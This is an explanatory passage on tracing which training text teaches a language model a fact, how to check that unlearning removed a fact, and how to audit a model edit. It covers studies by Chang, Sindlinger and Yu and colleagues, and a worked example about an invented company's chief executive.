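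In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied such a method, TrackStar, to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training text. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard word search, on 5,415 facts. To measure real influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage.

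| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Word search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The passages that most influence a model's answer often don't state the fact. Many mention only one of the two names in the fact, or reinforce a general expectation. In one case, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a professor also called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. This mismatch shrank as models grew and trained for longer.

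*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in small models trained on Wikipedia. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 19% named both the subject and the object, and 66% named only one of them. Influence methods did much better on some grammatical constructions. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the most influential sentences contained the tested construction.

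They also removed the supporting text and retrained the model. Their filter deleted every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact the model had learned, along with sentences that named just one of them if that name was uncommon. Accuracy on 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The original model answered about 660 of these facts correctly. The retrained model missed 261 of those, or roughly 40%, but correctly answered nearly 160 that the original had missed. Some of these gains came from removing mentions of competing answers. With few mentions of Warsaw left, for example, the model could predict "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

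Around 60% of the learned facts survived the removal of their most obvious sources. Some of these answers may be good guesses, since the model chose from a fixed list of candidates. Others may come from sentences the filter missed. "She was born in London" states a birthplace without naming the person, and London is probably too common a name for the filter to have removed every mention. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the changes could be due to chance.

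Measurement error may explain part of the mismatch between influence and content. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. Standard attribution methods did worse as more documents stated the same fact. One method, TRAK, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document and under 10% when each appeared in 50.

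Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss. If p is the probability a model gives a token in a training document, the gradient of −log p contains the factor 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 for a token with p = 0.99 and 0.5 for a token with p = 0.5. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them further. When the researchers removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

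The same factor complicates Chang and colleagues' extra training step. Extra training on a passage that states a fact the model already knows will change its answer little, even if such passages originally taught it the fact. The single-name passages affect the finished model, but this does not show that they mattered most during training.

The distributional account makes the influence of single-name passages less surprising, since a model also learns from them which words tend to accompany a name. It provides no way to divide responsibility among thousands of passages. An auditor who finds a false claim in the training text can report that the text contained it, and can call the passage influential if a training step on that passage raises the claim's probability. The auditor would need to retrain the model without the passage before saying that the model would not otherwise have made the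 claim. Even that test can mislead when 50 other passages contain the same claim, because removing any one of them may change nothing.

### Checking that a fact is gone

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text. The best comparison is a model that never saw the text, like the one Zhao and colleagues used to check deletion from their external database. Developers of large models can rarely afford to train such a comparison model, so most checks rely on the altered model's answers.

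Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that such a check could miss knowledge the model still has. A model that fails a direct question may still answer it with thinking, complete a passage from the original source, or recognize the right name in a list. A thorough check therefore includes questions in several wordings, in both directions, in multiple-choice form and with thinking, as well as questions about facts that would reveal the deleted one. Failure on all of them is good evidence that ordinary users will not see the fact. The questions that drew 1,000 wrong answers in Gekhman and colleagues' study are a reason not to conclude that the fact is gone.

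A second kind of check is to train a probe on the model's hidden states for other facts, then test whether it still ranks the deleted answer above plausible alternatives. The probe reads hidden states, not weights, but if the link between the question and the answer is not in the prompt, it must come from the weights. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuned models could no longer recall a fact, but their hidden states still seemed to encode information about it.

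A trace does not always mean that unlearning failed. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, the retrained model still gave many of the right answers, though it had never seen the deleted sentences. The auditor should compare the trace with what a model could infer from the remaining text, using a retrained model if there is one. Otherwise, similar facts that the model never saw can serve as a rough control. If the probe does no better on the deleted fact than on these, the auditor can report that this probe found no trace, though a better probe might.

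The distributional account explains why deleting every explicit statement of a fact may not be enough to remove it from a model, as happened when Karkada and colleagues erased the direct links between months. It does not identify which weights to change or how much of the remaining evidence a developer should remove. If someone asks a company to delete a home address, the company may also have to delete the name of the city, but probably not everything the model has learned about that city.

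### One chief executive, from the first question to an edit

Suppose an auditor wants to know what an open model has learned about the chief executive of Norvale Foods, an invented company. Ruth Aldana replaced Peter Marsh in 2021 and still holds the post. WikiProfile leaves out facts that change over time, such as this one, so the auditor first has to choose a date and check that the model's training text extends beyond 2021. Models may also be less accurate about business than about other subjects. In Ghosh and colleagues' sample, 68.9% of GPT-4.1's statements about business were true, compared with 75.7% of those about places.

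The auditor asks each question eight times and gets these invented results:

| Prompt | Right without thinking | Right with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A company profile that stops just before the name | 8 | – |
| Who is the chief executive of Norvale Foods? | 7 | 8 |
| Who runs Norvale Foods? | 5 | 7 |
| Which company does Ruth Aldana lead? | 1 | 6 |
| Ruth Aldana is the chief executive of which firm? | 0 | 5 |

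The model has encoded the fact but recalls it only with thinking, by Calderon and colleagues' definitions. The auditor can report that users who ask about the company will usually get the right name, and that users who ask about Aldana usually will not unless thinking is switched on. Eight wrong answers out of eight do not show that the model is always wrong, because a model that is right 10% of the time would still get all eight wrong with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%.

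The auditor next uses Merullo and colleagues' regression to estimate how often Aldana's name appeared in the training text, and gets 300. The regression's estimates for single names often miss by more than a factor of ten, so the true count may well lie outside the range of 30 to 3,000. Some estimates are much closer. For example, the regression predicted 59 mentions of Caroline Bright, the actor Will Smith's mother, and the true count was 48. The auditor cannot use the estimate to name a source or to say how often Aldana and Norvale appeared together.

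To test whether the model's hidden states contain the fact, the auditor uses a probe that ranks proposed answers, because linear maps from a company to its chief executive work badly. The wrong answers should include the founder, the finance director and Marsh, because they all appear in text about Norvale. If the probe ranks Aldana first, and does no better than chance on companies the model has never encountered, the auditor can report that the hidden states distinguish the chief executive from other people closely associated with the company. If it ranks Marsh first, the model may have learned mostly from older text. Neither result identifies the weights that store the fact.

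Now suppose that Daniel Okoro replaces Aldana and the developer edits the model with ROME. Both questions about the company produce "Okoro" eight times out of eight, so the auditor can report that the edit works for those wordings. With thinking, however, the model still answers "Norvale Foods" when asked which company Aldana leads, so the old association remains in the other direction. The auditor should also ask who led the company in 2023. The answer should still be Aldana if the edit was an update, but not if it was made to fulfill a request to delete personal data.

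The edit could also have damaged the rest of the model. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose about fiftyfold. Earlier research had linked such increases to edits whose subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Many short company names fit that description. The auditor therefore measures perplexity before and after the edit, and both times asks the model about the chief executives of several other companies. If the results are unchanged, the auditor can report that these tests found no wider damage.

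After the edit, an internal reading might show "Okoro" becoming the top candidate many layers earlier than "Aldana" used to, as "Germany" did in Benz and colleagues' edit of Elon Musk's birthplace. The new answer could still be right, but its early appearance would be a reason to test more wordings before reporting that the developer has updated the fact.
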